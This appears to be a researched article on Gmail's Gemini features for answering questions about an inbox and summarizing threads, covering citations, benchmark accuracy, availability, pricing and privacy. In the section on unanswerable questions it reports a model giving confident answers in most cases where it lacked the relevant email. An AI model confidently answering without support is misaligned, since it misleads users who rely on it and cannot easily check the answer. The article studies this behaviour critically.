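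Google doesn't explain how Gmail interprets phrases like "last year". Gmail could convert the phrase into a range of dates and search only within it. That would be fast, but if the plumber's email arrived a few days outside the range, Gemini would never receive it. Alternatively, Gmail could search without regard to date and let Gemini interpret the phrase, for which it would need today's date and the date of each email. This would avoid excluding emails that fall just outside the range, but it would also let in more old emails, which would take up limited space in the prompt.

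Embeddings alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The phrase "last year" in a question resembles "last year" in an email, whatever year the email is from. An email from 2019 that begins "Following our work for you last year" might therefore score too high.

Relative dates cause similar trouble. If a plumber writes "I can come tomorrow" on 3 March, the visit is on 4 March, but a model can work this out only if it has the email's date. On its help page, Google suggests asking for the "confirmation number for my flight tomorrow". To answer that, the system needs the current date in the user's time zone.

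### What a citation proves

Google hasn't published how Gmail attaches the citations in an overview. AI systems generally do this in one of two ways. The software can number the emails in the prompt, have the model write the source email's number after each statement, and turn those numbers into links. Or the model can write its answer without numbers, and a separate program can look for the email that best matches each sentence.

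Either method can cite the wrong email. When the model writes the citation numbers itself, it predicts them like the rest of its text, so it can write 2 instead of 3. When a separate program adds the links, it may pick an email that closely resembles the sentence but contradicts it. For example, "The quote is 4,200" and "The quote is no longer 4,200" share almost all their words.

Lichtenberg describes the citations as "exact", and users can check the original source through them. A link does prove that the email exists, which has some value given that Bard invented emails in 2023. But the emails Bard listed as its sources were also real, and a real email can be unrelated to the sentence that cites it.

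A subtler mistake is to combine two emails wrongly. Suppose the reminder about the tap reads "Call Pete the plumber", and the estimate for the bath came from a different company, whose owner signed only the firm's name. Gemini might write that Pete quoted 4,200 for the bathroom and cite both emails. Each email supports part of that sentence, but Pete never quoted for anything. A user who opens the estimate and sees 4,200 will probably think they have checked the answer, even though they had asked for the name.

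The citations in Google's plumber example come at the end of the overview, so users can't tell from them which detail came from which email. 9to5Google describes them as citations to past threads. If a link opens a thirty-message thread, the user still has to find the relevant sentence, and a keyword search in the browser may be the quickest way.

### Summarizing a thread

A thread summary needs no search, so the software only has to pass the open conversation to the model. Without duplicate text, forty replies of a hundred words each total about 4,000 words, so the whole conversation fits easily into the context window of a current model like Gemini. The summary still has to leave things out, and in a long argument over a price, it may include an offer that somebody later withdrew.

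According to Google's privacy hub, when the administrator of a work account switches off a source, Gemini stops searching it for background but can still analyze a document that the user has open. The same should apply to an open email thread, though thread summaries aren't mentioned in that explanation.

Gmail keeps a summary up to date as the conversation continues. Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025), which announced the predecessor of today's thread summaries, said that later replies would be added to the synopsis. It doesn't specify whether Gemini rereads the entire thread each time or revises the old summary using the new message. Revising takes less computing power, but an early mistake could carry over from one version to the next.

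A summary can also go out of date without any new reply. The 2025 white paper includes a sample email summary by Gemini that says two colleagues hope to have a presentation ready at 8AM "tomorrow morning". Anyone who reads it a day late will have the wrong date, unless Gmail rewrites the summary or the software replaces "tomorrow" with the actual day.

A summary also can't include anything outside its thread. If the plumber replies to the original email with a lower price, the summary should include it. But if he sends the new price in a separate email with the subject "Revised quote", Gmail will normally treat that as a new conversation, and the summary of the first thread will still show the old price.

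## How often are the answers right?

Google hasn't published an accuracy figure for inbox questions or thread summaries, and no outside group appears to have measured either one. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who built similar systems and tested them on other people's email. In the most similar test, about 93% of the answers were right, but each question was based on a single email. Systems did worse on questions that draw on many emails, and several of the questions Google suggests asking are of that kind.

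### What reviewers reported

The New York Times (2026) published its first impressions on 15 January, a week after the launch. The Oman Observer ran the column the next day as *AI in gmail. Here’s what to know* (2026). In its two sample questions, a user asks for the name of a job recruiter they met last month and for the plumber who fixed a toilet last year. The columnist liked the feature and expected it to help people with bloated inboxes, because a search for "plumber" can return a lot of irrelevant mail.

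But the column doesn't include Gmail's answers or make clear whether the columnist typed those exact questions. It mentions no mistakes, which is weak evidence of accuracy from one person who has had a week to try the feature.

The columnist gave more detail about AI Inbox, the separate page of to-dos and topics. It listed a preschool enrollment discussion and a pediatrician's questionnaire as tasks, and left out the marketing messages that had arrived around them. That is a good result, but finding things that need attention now is a different job from answering questions. AI Inbox doesn't have to interpret a question or find an old email from a stranger.

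In emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn’t Hallucinate Flight Changes*, a user describes a less successful case, which also involved a neighboring feature. A card in the inbox showed a flight leaving at 1:15 PM, in red, with 3:20 PM crossed out. The arrival time was 2:40 PM, with 6:40 PM crossed out. Travelers would take that format to mean the booking had changed, but the airline hadn't changed anything. The crossed-out times belonged to the return flight, which was in the same email, so whichever program made the card had the right email but misinterpreted it. The user blames Gemini, though Gmail could highlight bookings long before Gemini existed.

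Some complaints are too vague to be useful. In a forum thread called *Gemini fabricating information*, a user reports that Gemini guessed at parts of an email timeline it couldn't read. Another member asked whether this had happened on the Gemini website, in the desktop app or in Gmail. The answer matters because a mistake by the Gemini app is weak evidence about Gmail's search bar, which may use a different model and a different search.

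### How small error rates add up

Estimating an error rate requires asking many questions with known answers. Without such a test of Gmail, simple arithmetic can at least show what to expect from any system of this kind.

An inbox answer can be wrong because the search missed the right email or because Gemini misread it. Suppose, for illustration, that the search finds the right email 90% of the time and Gemini then reads it correctly 95% of the time. Then 85.5% of the answers would be right (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855).

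Suppose the answer needs four emails, and the search finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then finds all four 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of the time. Errors in the reading step lower the share of right answers to about 62%.

| Emails the answer needs | Right answers if the search finds each email 90% of the time | Right answers if it finds each email 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 94% |
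| 4 | 62% | 91% |
| 10 | 33% | 86% |

The table keeps the accuracy of the reading step at 95% however many emails there are, which is optimistic. But it probably underestimates the search step by assuming that each email is found independently. Invoices from one supplier look alike, so a search that finds one will tend to find the rest. In the extreme case, where the search finds either all ten emails or none, the figure in the bottom row rises from 33% to 85.5%.

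If a mailbox holds six invoices from Sandbox Supplies, the supplier in Google's example, and payment confirmations for four of them, a search with a 90% chance of finding each email will find all ten about 35% of the time.

The user is much more likely to notice some of the resulting mistakes than others. If the search finds a paid invoice but misses its confirmation, the invoice appears in the list of unpaid ones, and the user can look at it and check the bank account. With four paid invoices, this happens to at least one of them 31% of the time. If the search misses an unpaid invoice, the overview simply has one item fewer. At least one of the two unpaid invoices goes missing 19% of the time, and nothing in the answer gives it away. (The supplier will presumably bring it up eventually.)

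### Tests on Enron's email

Few people will share a private mailbox for research, so most tests use the emails of employees at Enron, an energy company. A US regulator released these emails in 2003 during an investigation.

*EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 528,304 questions about 103,638 of these emails, from 150 inboxes. A language model wrote each question from a single email, and the question then had to pass several checks. Given ten similar emails, a model had to pick out the one that held the answer. Two different models had to give the same answer after reading the email, and neither could guess it without the email. The best system in the paper answered 81.2% of the questions correctly. It combined a keyword search, which returned five emails, with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

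In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o in October on 400 of the EnronQA questions, using 99 people's inboxes. Their setup matches Google's short description of Gmail quite well, since it searches the user's own mail and has a language model answer from the top five emails. The search method, SPLADE, uses a neural network to decide how much weight each word should get. It put the right email in the top five for 93.5% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly, according to another model that compared its answers with the reference answers.

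Most of the mistakes began with the search, judging by the paper's figures. The model got 371 questions right and 29 wrong. The search missed the right email for 26 questions, and the model got 20 of those wrong. (It got the other six right, presumably because another email contained the same fact.) When the search found the right email, the model answered 365 of 374 questions correctly, or about 98%. Changing the model made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini scored 91.2% and Kimi K2.6 scored 90.2%.

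A system that can search more than once may do better. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) describes ART·E, an email agent that searches by keyword, opens promising emails and decides when it has enough to answer. Corbitt's team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions from batches of 20 Enron emails, then removed those that didn't sound like something a user would ask. OpenAI's o3 answered 90% of them correctly using the same tools. A much smaller model that the team trained for this task reached 96% and was far cheaper than o3, which cost $55 per 1,000 searches. Google hasn't said whether it trains a version of Gemini for inbox questions.

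These scores are encouraging, but it would be a mistake to read them as Gmail's.

 

The inboxes in the test by Chen and colleagues held between 41 and 1,023 emails, with a median of 273. A Gmail account that someone has used for 15 years may hold tens of thousands, and so many more emails that look like the right one. (Corbitt's inboxes were that large.)

The questions also tend to contain names and words from the email, because a model wrote them while looking at it. A person searching an inbox may have forgotten those details, such as a plumber's name. Ryan and colleagues think the shared wording is why plain keyword search did so well on their questions. It found the right email 87.5% of the time, against 54.1% for a search that compared embeddings.

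On the other hand, Google knows which emails a user opens and whom they write to, while the researchers had no such data for ranking Enron's emails. Gmail could do better or worse than 93% on the same kind of question.

### Does the wording matter?

Chen and colleagues mainly studied whether a system gives the same answer when someone rewords a question. They had a model rewrite each question in ten styles and checked that every version still asked for the same information.

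Hinting at the question instead of asking it lowered the score by 3.2 points. Casual and formal wording made no clear difference. Surrounding the question with chatter lowered the score by 3 points with SPLADE but by 26 points with an ordinary keyword search, because the extra words pulled in the wrong emails. Of the emails the keyword search had found for the plain question, it still found 95.7% with the least padding and 44.6% with the most.

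The researchers also used a program to add grammatical features of four varieties of English, and each variety lowered the score. Indian English lowered it most, by 3.9 points. The program added as many features as it could, which the paper calls a deliberate worst case, so the drop would probably be smaller for real speakers.

Google advises users who don't get an overview to try a more descriptive phrase. This is sensible if the added details are likely to appear in the email, such as "bathroom" or "quote". Adding background that the email is unlikely to mention, such as how the shower started leaking, will probably make the results worse.

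### Questions that need many emails

Even in the test on Enron's mail, some kinds of question were harder than others. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 98.4% of questions about causes, but only 80% of those that involved gathering several items. There were just 45 of these gathering questions, and each was based on a single email. Google's invoice question is harder because the items are in different emails.

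In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested questions closer to that. They had language models invent four workplace projects, each with 22 to 25 employees who emailed each other for more than three months. Then they asked two research agents 100 questions. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4 and could search repeatedly. Some questions were about who had worked on something, and others called for a complete status report.

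GPT-5.4 also graded the answers on several scales from 0 to 1. The four projects' average scores for faithfulness, or how well the emails the agent found supported its answer, ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. Their average scores for completeness, or how much of the reference answer's key information the agent covered, ranged from 0.41 to 0.67. The agents seldom made things up, but on average they left out between a third and nearly three-fifths of the key information, even though the mailboxes held only 127 to 181 emails.

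This measures the same problem as the missing invoice example. If a manager asks for the milestones of "Project Astro" and gets four of the seven, each of the four will have a real email behind it, so checking those emails may not reveal that three are missing.

The agents tested were not Gmail's, and the emails were synthetic. An agent that can search ten times also has an advantage over a search bar that has to respond in a few seconds. Still, Gmail probably has the same problem, since two different agents had it on all four projects.

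*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5% of 206 tasks in a synthetic mailbox of 65 emails. Many of the tasks, such as creating folders or scheduling meetings, did not involve answering questions. On tasks that involved reading messages, the same model passed 35.9%. But one of the benchmark's questions asks for the percentage of unread mail from each sender, keeping only senders above 50% and sorting them in descending order, which few people are likely to ask Gmail. *EmailBench* also ran each model only once, and some tasks needed tools that the models didn't have. The result is a reason to distrust counts and percentages in an overview, but it is almost no help in estimating how often Gmail would correctly answer a simpler question, such as the name of a plumber.

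### When the answer isn't there

People will sometimes ask about things that were never in their mail, but most tests leave such questions out. Every question in EnronQA and WinSyn has an answer in a known email. WinSyn suggests adding unanswerable questions.

The best substitute comes from Chen and colleagues. They examined 237 cases in which GPT-5.6 Terra never received the right email, counting both the original questions and the ten rewrites. In 55 of them, the model reported that the information was missing, and in six it hedged. In the other 176, or 74%, it gave a confident answer anyway.

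The researchers had told the model to use only the emails and to answer in one sentence, which left little room to express doubt. A better prompt or training might help. Corbitt's team rewarded ART·E most for a correct answer, less for saying it couldn't find one, and least for a wrong answer. Corbitt reports that ART·E made up fewer answers than any model the team compared it with, including o3.

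If one question in ten had no answer in the mailbox, and the model handled only 23% of those correctly, as GPT-5.6 Terra did with the missing emails, its accuracy would fall from 92.8% on ordinary questions to about 86% overall.

If the plumber quoted by phone and a tiler quoted by email, the overview's most likely mistake is to name the tiler, and it could cite a real quote in support.

### Old prices and wrong people

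Finding only an outdated email is worse than finding none, because the outdated email still answers the question. Suppose a plumber emails a price and later emails a lower one, and the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each email. It will find only the old price 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. In those cases, even a model that reads perfectly will report the old price.

The Enron tests can't show how often this goes wrong. Ryan and colleagues removed near-duplicate emails, emails that appeared in full inside another, and most emails of fewer than 50 words. These are normal data-cleaning steps, but they could remove a revised quote that differs from the first only in price, or a short correction such as "Actually, I can do it for 3,900." GPT-5.6 Terra answered 94.7% of 57 questions about time correctly, but each of those questions had only one source email.

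Outside email, researchers have begun to test for this directly. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a benchmark built from long series of conversations with an assistant. To score well, a model has to combine facts from several conversations and avoid any that a later conversation has made invalid. A version for mailboxes, with rescheduled flights and revised quotes, would be useful.

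Similar names are another source of mistakes that the benchmarks mostly avoid. A user with two contacts called Dave might ask what Dave charged, and EnronQA's check for specific questions should exclude anything so ambiguous. Mix-ups happened all the same. Chen and colleagues sorted 118 wrong answers that the model gave despite having the right email, many of them to the same question in different words. In 24 cases, it had answered from one of the other four emails. In 54, it had put in a wrong value or attached a real fact to the wrong person or event, much as the flight card attached the return times to the outbound trip. (Another 21 weren't really the model's fault, because the reference answer was defective or the grading too strict.)

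### Summaries and citations

Thread summaries don't require a search, which caused most of the errors in the Enron test. Working from the messages themselves seems to go well when someone wants a particular fact. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 98 of 100 questions that depended on earlier messages in a thread, its best result across the four question groups.

Summarizing differs from answering a question because nobody has told the model which fact matters. The closest tasks in these tests are WinSyn's daily briefings and status reports. The two agents' completeness on them averaged 0.50 and 0.43, compared with 0.67 and 0.60 on shorter answers. Some of the gap must come from emails that the agents never found, so a model given the whole thread should leave out less, though how much less is unknown. A summary is also supposed to leave things out, so a fair test would first need people to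 agree on which points in a thread are essential.

WinSyn's scores are also relevant to citations. The grader compared the emails each agent had found with those behind the reference answer, and the average scores were only 0.38 to 0.55, while the scores for faithfulness were around 0.9. An answer can therefore have a real email behind nearly every sentence and still rest on a poor selection of emails. Clicking the citations wouldn't reveal this, because each cited email would support its sentence. A proper test of citations would need reference answers with sentences linked to particular emails. Sutradhar and colleagues made those links but didn't use them in grading.

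### Is an inbox safer than the web?

Android Authority expected AI Overviews to hallucinate less in an inbox than on the web. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports on an analysis of web answers that the startup Oumi carried out for the New York Times. But that daily total depends on how many people search the web, and Gmail's would be far smaller even if half its answers were wrong.

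Ryan and colleagues tested a model on questions without any documents, and then with the right document some of the time and a random one otherwise. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model did better without documents unless it got the right one at least 85% of the time. On the Enron questions, systems without documents scored below 5%, and getting the right email more often always helped.

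When a web search fails, a model may still answer correctly because it has often learned public facts in training. It won't have learned private ones, such as who the user's plumber is. Limiting the model to the inbox keeps out jokes and falsehoods that strangers post online, but if the search misses the relevant email, the model has nothing else to go on. Public facts also often appear on more than one web page, so a search engine that misses one page with a museum's opening hours can find them on another. The time of a dental appointment may be in only one email.

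## Who can use the feature, and what does it cost?

Most adults with a Gmail account can now get thread summaries at no extra cost. Asking questions about an inbox still requires a paid plan, which starts at $4.99 a month for an individual in the United States. The user must also have Gmail in English. In Europe and Japan, Google doesn't offer inbox questions on personal accounts.

At the start of December 2026, access depended on the type of account:

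| Account | Thread summaries | Inbox questions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, no paid plan | Yes, worldwide | No |
| Personal, with Google AI Plus, Pro or Ultra | Yes, worldwide | Yes, except in Europe (including Switzerland and the UK) and Japan |
| Work or school, eligible plan | Yes, worldwide | Yes, worldwide |
| Work or school, any other plan | Yes, worldwide | No |

Some limits apply whatever the account:

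| Limit | Thread summaries | Inbox questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | English |
| Minimum age | 18 | Not listed separately |
| Devices | Web, Android, iOS | Web; Gmail app only with a personal paid plan |
| Settings | Smart features on | Smart features on |

TuttoAndroid lists the eligible work plans as the Starter, Standard and Plus versions of both Business and Enterprise, and Frontline Plus. Accounts with Google AI Pro for Education or AI Expanded Access also qualify. Schools that use Google's education apps without one of these add-ons get only thread summaries.

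The device limit for work accounts is the least certain entry. According to Google's help page in August, people with work and school accounts could ask questions of their inbox only on the web. The same page listed the US as the only supported country, which stopped being true in September, so the device limit may have changed too.

Because of the country limits, someone in Berlin who pays for the most expensive Google AI plan can't ask their personal inbox who the plumber was, but they can ask their work inbox if their employer has Business Starter. TuttoAndroid lists Switzerland and the UK separately from "Europe", so "Europe" presumably means the European Economic Area. Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview* lists the same four places as having smart features off by default. Privacy law is probably the reason for both the country limits and the default setting.

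That default also affects the free summaries. Google offers them in Japanese, but a user in Tokyo who has never changed the setting won't see them.

A user in São Paulo can read thread summaries in Portuguese but has to switch Gmail to English before asking a question. Google doesn't say on its help page how well Gmail then answers from emails in Portuguese. The tests on Enron's mail don't measure this, since they used English questions about English emails.

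### What the plans cost

Google AI Plus is the cheapest plan that includes inbox questions. Google brought it to the US in January at $7.99 a month. In June, Google cut the price to $4.99 and doubled the storage to 400 GB, according to *Google AI Plus Just Got A Welcomed Upgrade* (Ahmed, 2026). *Google's $5 AI plan is getting a major downgrade starting November 13* (Bhatia, 2026) reported in October that the plan, still $5, would lose some of its models.

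Google AI Pro costs $19.99 a month and AI Ultra costs $99.99, according to *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026). A $200 version of Ultra has higher usage limits in the Gemini app. Google cut its price from $250 in May (Google, 2026). These are US prices, and prices vary by country.

Google doesn't advertise better inbox answers on its more expensive plans, so someone who wants only this feature has no obvious reason to buy more than AI Plus. However, Google may use a smaller model for AI Plus subscribers' inbox questions. Since 13 November, those subscribers have been unable to choose Google's more capable Pro models in the Gemini app and AI Mode. The email to subscribers that Sharma describes concerns those two products, not Gmail, so Google may instead use the same model for everyone's inbox questions.

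For simple questions it might not matter much, since changing the model made little difference in the Enron test by Chen and colleagues.

The $4.99 plan also includes storage and other AI tools, so it is hard to say how much of the price pays for Gmail. Someone who already subscribes for the storage gets inbox questions at no extra cost. When Google launched AI Plus in the US, it let subscribers share all the benefits with up to five family members. If that covers inbox questions, six people can have them for about 83 cents each a month. Someone who subscribes for one month only to find a plumber's name pays the full $4.99, though a few keyword searches might have found it.

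Organizations get the feature as part of an eligible plan, but their administrators can turn it off. According to Google's April instructions, which devicebase reprinted, inbox questions are available by default if the administrator has enabled both Gemini in Gmail and Workspace Intelligence's access to Gmail. If an employee on an eligible plan never sees an overview, the administrator may have turned off one of these settings.

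### From US subscribers to most of the world

Google launched inbox questions on 8 January only for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US, starting on the web, according to Android Authority. AI Plus subscribers had to wait for access.

Google promised thread summaries "for everyone at no cost", but as late as May, its list of Gemini features in Gmail still limited the free summaries to US accounts. Paying subscribers could get them worldwide in eight languages.

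Business customers were next to get the feature. On 19 February, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) announced that those in Gemini Alpha, a program for testing features before their general release, could now ask questions of their inboxes, such as "What's the latest status of the Acme contract?"

Two months later, on 22 April, Google released the feature to the Business, Enterprise and Frontline Plus plans, and to schools with Google AI Pro for Education. Google's feature list for May shows that these customers, too, could use it only in the US and in English.

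Google added inbox questions to AI Plus with much less publicity. In May, Google's help page listed only AI Pro and Ultra for inbox questions in the Gmail app. By June, it also listed AI Plus. In its May roundup of subscription news, Google told AI Plus subscribers they were getting AI Inbox but didn't mention inbox questions. The change came at about the same time as the price cut, which Schenck (2026) reported on 8 June in *Google's most affordable AI plan just got much more tempting*. Together, the two changes lowered the minimum price of inbox questions from about $20 a month to $5.

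Free thread summaries also spread beyond the US in June, and the news again came from a help page. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) says a reporter in India noticed summaries on a free Gmail account, then found that Google had updated its documentation. At that point, the summaries appeared on only a few of the reporter's threads. eWeek also relied on Google's documentation, so neither report shows how quickly the summaries reached most people.

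In mid-September Google extended inbox questions to paying users worldwide who have Gmail in English. Cloud Captains, which sells Google Workspace licenses, covered the expansion in *AI Overviews in Gmail* (2026), a notice dated 15 September, and TuttoAndroid reported it a day later. Cloud Captains promises an "immediate, accurate answer" to a question about the final budget agreed with a supplier, but no published test supports that promise.

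The feature for asking questions of an inbox is now more widely available than some of Gmail's other AI features. When Google brought AI Inbox and the voice assistant Gmail Live to work accounts in October, it limited both to English-speaking users in the US, according to *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026).

In the latest expansion, Google began giving thread summaries to all Workspace users aged 18 and older on 10 November, whatever plan their organization has. It allowed up to 15 days for the feature to appear, so the rollout should have finished around 25 November. The expansion includes people who use Gmail through a school (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*). But the age limit excludes most pupils, so in schools the change mainly benefits teachers.

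### Will inbox questions become free?

On launch day, Whitwam predicted that the subscriber-only features, including inbox questions, would probably reach all Gmail users eventually. Thread summaries were a good precedent because they went from paid to free in the US that same day and worldwide later.

The prediction hasn't yet come true for inbox questions. Every personal plan in TuttoAndroid's September list is paid. Google's November post lists the Gemini features now included in every Workspace plan, and inbox questions aren't among them, but this is weaker evidence because the post was mainly about work accounts.

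Inbox questions have also been behind the paywall for almost eleven months, compared with about eight for automatic thread summaries. But a single precedent is a poor basis for predicting when the paywall will end, and Google never promised a date.

Cost may partly explain why Google charges for inbox questions but not for thread summaries. Every question needs a new search and a new answer, whereas Gmail could store a summary and show it again. But Gmail summarizes threads automatically for far more people, so summaries could easily cost more overall. Google may also want to keep at least one useful Gmail feature for paying users.

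Google's recent decisions about its other AI products give mixed evidence on whether free users will be able to ask questions of their inboxes. The price of AI Plus fell by more than a third in June, but in October Google updated its documentation to remove newer models from the Gemini app for free users and AI Plus subscribers. Google seems less likely to expand free access in one product while restricting it in another, although a limited number of free inbox questions per month would be consistent with both decisions. Whitwam's prediction had no deadline, so for now it is best treated as unfulfilled rather than wrong.

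### What Google's figures show about demand

Google has published several figures on what people want from AI in email, but apparently none on how many people have used AI Overviews to ask a question about their inbox.

The best-known figure comes from Barnes, who told reporters that 85% of surveyed users find AI in Gmail most helpful when it draws on their own content. Munis doesn't report how many people Google surveyed or how it worded the question, and both matter a good deal.

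Even if the 85% figure is accurate, it compares one kind of AI with another. Suppose 60 out of 100 users would rather have no AI in Gmail. Most of those 60 could still agree that an assistant that knows their email is more helpful than one that doesn't, so the survey could produce 85% even though a majority didn't want the product. As far as the published result shows, respondents also weren't asked to pay, and asking questions of an inbox costs money.

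Munis also reports a December poll by Google Workspace and The Harris Poll, in which 92% of knowledge workers aged 22 to 39 wanted AI with personalization. These younger office workers are probably keener on such tools than Gmail's three billion users as a whole. "Personalization" could also mean many things besides searching old email, such as drafts that sound like the user.

A third figure measures behavior, which is usually better evidence than opinion. According to Google's internal data, 70% of business users who used Help Me Write in Gmail or Docs took Gemini's suggestion. But this leaves out everyone who never tried the tool. It also appears to count people rather than drafts, so someone who accepted one draft and rejected the next twenty might be part of the 70%. Applying the figure to inbox questions would also be risky, because people can judge a draft just by reading it, but they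 have to check an answer against their emails.

Barnes was more cautious about demand in his March interview with Lichtenberg. He described three kinds of users: enthusiasts who accept some risk, people who aren't sure what relationship they want with AI, and pragmatists who want one specific problem solved. He didn't say how many users belong to each group. Inbox questions should suit the pragmatists well, because the only setup is in the settings and the only new habit is typing a full sentence, but it's unclear whether many of them will pay $5 a month for the feature.

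According to eWeek's headline, Google is rolling out summaries to more than a billion users. That figure is the number of people who could see a summary, so it doesn't measure use. Gmail shows thread summaries automatically, so even a count of summaries displayed would mostly measure how often people open long threads. A count of inbox overviews would be somewhat more informative, since the user has to type something first. But according to Google's help page, users can enter "key phrases" as well as questions, so some overviews may appear for people who only wanted the list of emails.

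A more useful number would be the share of subscribers who are still asking their inbox questions a few months after their first one. Google could also count how often people run an ordinary search for the same thing right after reading an overview, which would suggest that the overview didn't give them what they needed or that they didn't trust it.

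## What happens to the contents of the mailbox?

Google's software has to read a user's mail to answer questions about it. Google promises not to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as Gemini, on personal mail, not to use the mail for advertising, and to process it in an isolated environment. People outside Google can verify very little of this, though they can check the settings that permit the processing, which are on by default in most of the world.

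### Where Google processes the mail

When a plumber emails a quote to a Gmail user, Google stores the message in its data centers. It encrypts the data in transit and at rest, according to Google's *How Gmail protects your privacy & keeps you in control*. This protects the quote from someone who taps the connection or steals a disk. Google's software can normally still read the quote, because it needs the text to filter spam and build a search index.

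Software was reading everyone's Gmail long before Gemini existed. Google's promises address separate questions: whether an employee sees the mail, whether a model learns from it, and whether it affects the ads a person sees.

Google told reporters at the launch briefing that Gemini handles Gmail requests in an isolated, secure architecture, according to BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI*. Google hasn't published the design, but "isolated" presumably means that it keeps one person's emails apart from other people's and from the systems that train its models. For work accounts, Google states more explicitly that nothing from one user's session can reach another user and that questions stay inside its internal environment. If Gemini needs a current fact such as an exchange rate, it looks in Google's own index of the web, so no outside website receives the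 question.

Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) says that Gemini "only processes what you ask for, then leaves your inbox". If Google keeps this promise, its software discards the prompt once Gemini has answered. The emails and the search index stay where they were. The description fits inbox questions better than thread summaries, since Gmail summarizes long conversations without being asked.

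### Training and advertising

Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* has the most precise statement for subscribers with personal accounts. It says that Gemini in Gmail uses their content to give more useful responses, and that Google doesn't use that content to "train or improve Gemini or other generative AI models". A spokesperson told Information Age that Google distinguishes between "the AI that helps you and the models we build for everyone".

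That still leaves Google room to learn from people's mail in other ways. According to its notice on smart features, Google may use a person's content and activity to improve those features while they are switched on. For example, Google used aggregated Gmail data to help develop Smart Compose, which suggests the next words as someone types. It also trained experimental ranking models on clicks in Gmail search. So Google could improve the search that finds the plumber's quote by studying how people use their mail, without breaking its promise about Gemini. According to the same notice, what Google has learned this way may persist after someone switches the features off or deletes the mail.

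Google also makes an exception for people who give permission, and it's easy to do so without thinking of it as permission. Personal Intelligence is an optional feature that lets the Gemini app and Google Search draw on a person's Gmail. Mail shared through it falls under those products' terms, and Google may use it to train models. Barnes told Lichtenberg that connecting Personal Intelligence to the Gemini app is "totally opt-in". But someone who has connected it can ask the plumber question in Gmail's search bar or in the Gemini app, and the rules for the same email depend on which one they use.

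Google promises not to "collect, scan, or use" the content of Workspace services for advertising, and it confirmed to BGR at launch that this applies to the new Gmail features. Until 2017 Google used the contents of personal mail to choose ads, which may be why many people assume it still does. Free Gmail accounts still show ads, but Google has to choose them using other information.

### What Google keeps, and who can see it

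After the launch briefing, BGR wrote that it was unclear how long Google would keep the data Gemini collects from emails and whether people would see it. Google has since answered the first question more fully than the second, and its answers depend on the type of account.

| | Personal account with a Google AI plan | Work or school account on a qualifying plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training of generative AI models | No, unless the user gives permission | No, unless the customer gives permission |
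| Advertising | No | No |
| Prompts and responses | Not stored without the user's permission | Stored for 90 days to indefinitely, as the administrator decides |
| Review by Google's staff | Not addressed in the Gemini commitments | None without permission |
| Ratings | No specific rule | Kept for up to 18 months |
| Basis of the promise | Google's public terms and policies | A contract with the organization |

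Work accounts have stronger legal protection, but their records may also be kept longer. The retention rule in Google's privacy hub mainly describes conversations in the Gemini side panel, and the hub doesn't specify whether a question typed into the search bar counts as one. Colleagues can't see these conversations, but administrators get audit logs of how people use Gemini in Gmail. If an employee asks the work inbox about a job interview elsewhere, the employer may have a record of it.

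For personal accounts, the promise not to store prompts covers Gemini. But Gmail evidently keeps some of what people type in its search box, since it shows them their recent searches. Google doesn't say whether an inbox question stays in that history after Gemini answers it.

When someone using a work account clicks "Bad suggestion" on an overview, Google receives the rating, along with a reason such as "not factually correct" and a comment if the user adds them. It receives the question and the answer only if the user ticks a box to share them. Google uses this feedback to follow trends, fix bugs and improve its safety features, but doesn't use it to train the models behind Workspace's AI features.

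Google's help page for inbox questions offers personal users the same rating buttons but doesn't describe what happens after they click one. Under the nearest rule for these users, a general one, Google anonymizes or aggregates interactions such as rejecting a spelling suggestion or reporting spam, and may use them to improve Workspace features. The rule probably covers a bad rating for an overview, but Google doesn't list that as an example.

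### Which promises can outsiders check?

Outsiders can't inspect what Google trains its models on. To test whether Google trains on email, a researcher could plant an invented sentence in thousands of emails and later see whether a new Gemini model can complete it. A correct completion would be strong evidence that Google had trained on the mail, but a failure would prove little, because models don't reproduce most of the text they learn from.

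The advertising promise is somewhat easier to test. Someone could set up pairs of identical accounts, send one account in each pair a lot of mail about an unusual hobby, and compare the ads. A large difference would need explaining, but a small leak could easily go unnoticed because other things also affect which ads people see.

Nobody outside Google can confirm that it deletes a prompt. Google points to independent auditors and lists certifications for Gemini, including ISO 27001 for information security, ISO 42001 for the management of AI, and FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services. These have some value because an auditor can ask for evidence that a company follows its own procedures. But certifying a management system falls well short of inspecting one model's training data, and a Gmail user can't ask the auditor about their own mailbox.

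Organizations have another form of protection because the promise is in their contract with Google. Under that contract, Google must process customer data only on the customer's instructions, and must not train or fine-tune the models behind its Workspace AI features on that data without prior permission. A company could sue over a breach, but only if it discovered the breach.

### The two switches

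Google divides smart features into three settings. An inbox question needs the first two in this table:

| Setting | Needed for inbox questions? | What stops working when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet | Yes | Sorting into Primary, Social and Promotions; Smart Compose; Smart Reply; summary cards for trips and parcels |
| Smart features in Google Workspace | Yes | Gemini across Workspace; events from Gmail in Calendar; personalized search in products like Drive |
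| Smart features in other Google products | No | Restaurant reservations in Maps; tickets and loyalty cards in Wallet; Personal Intelligence |

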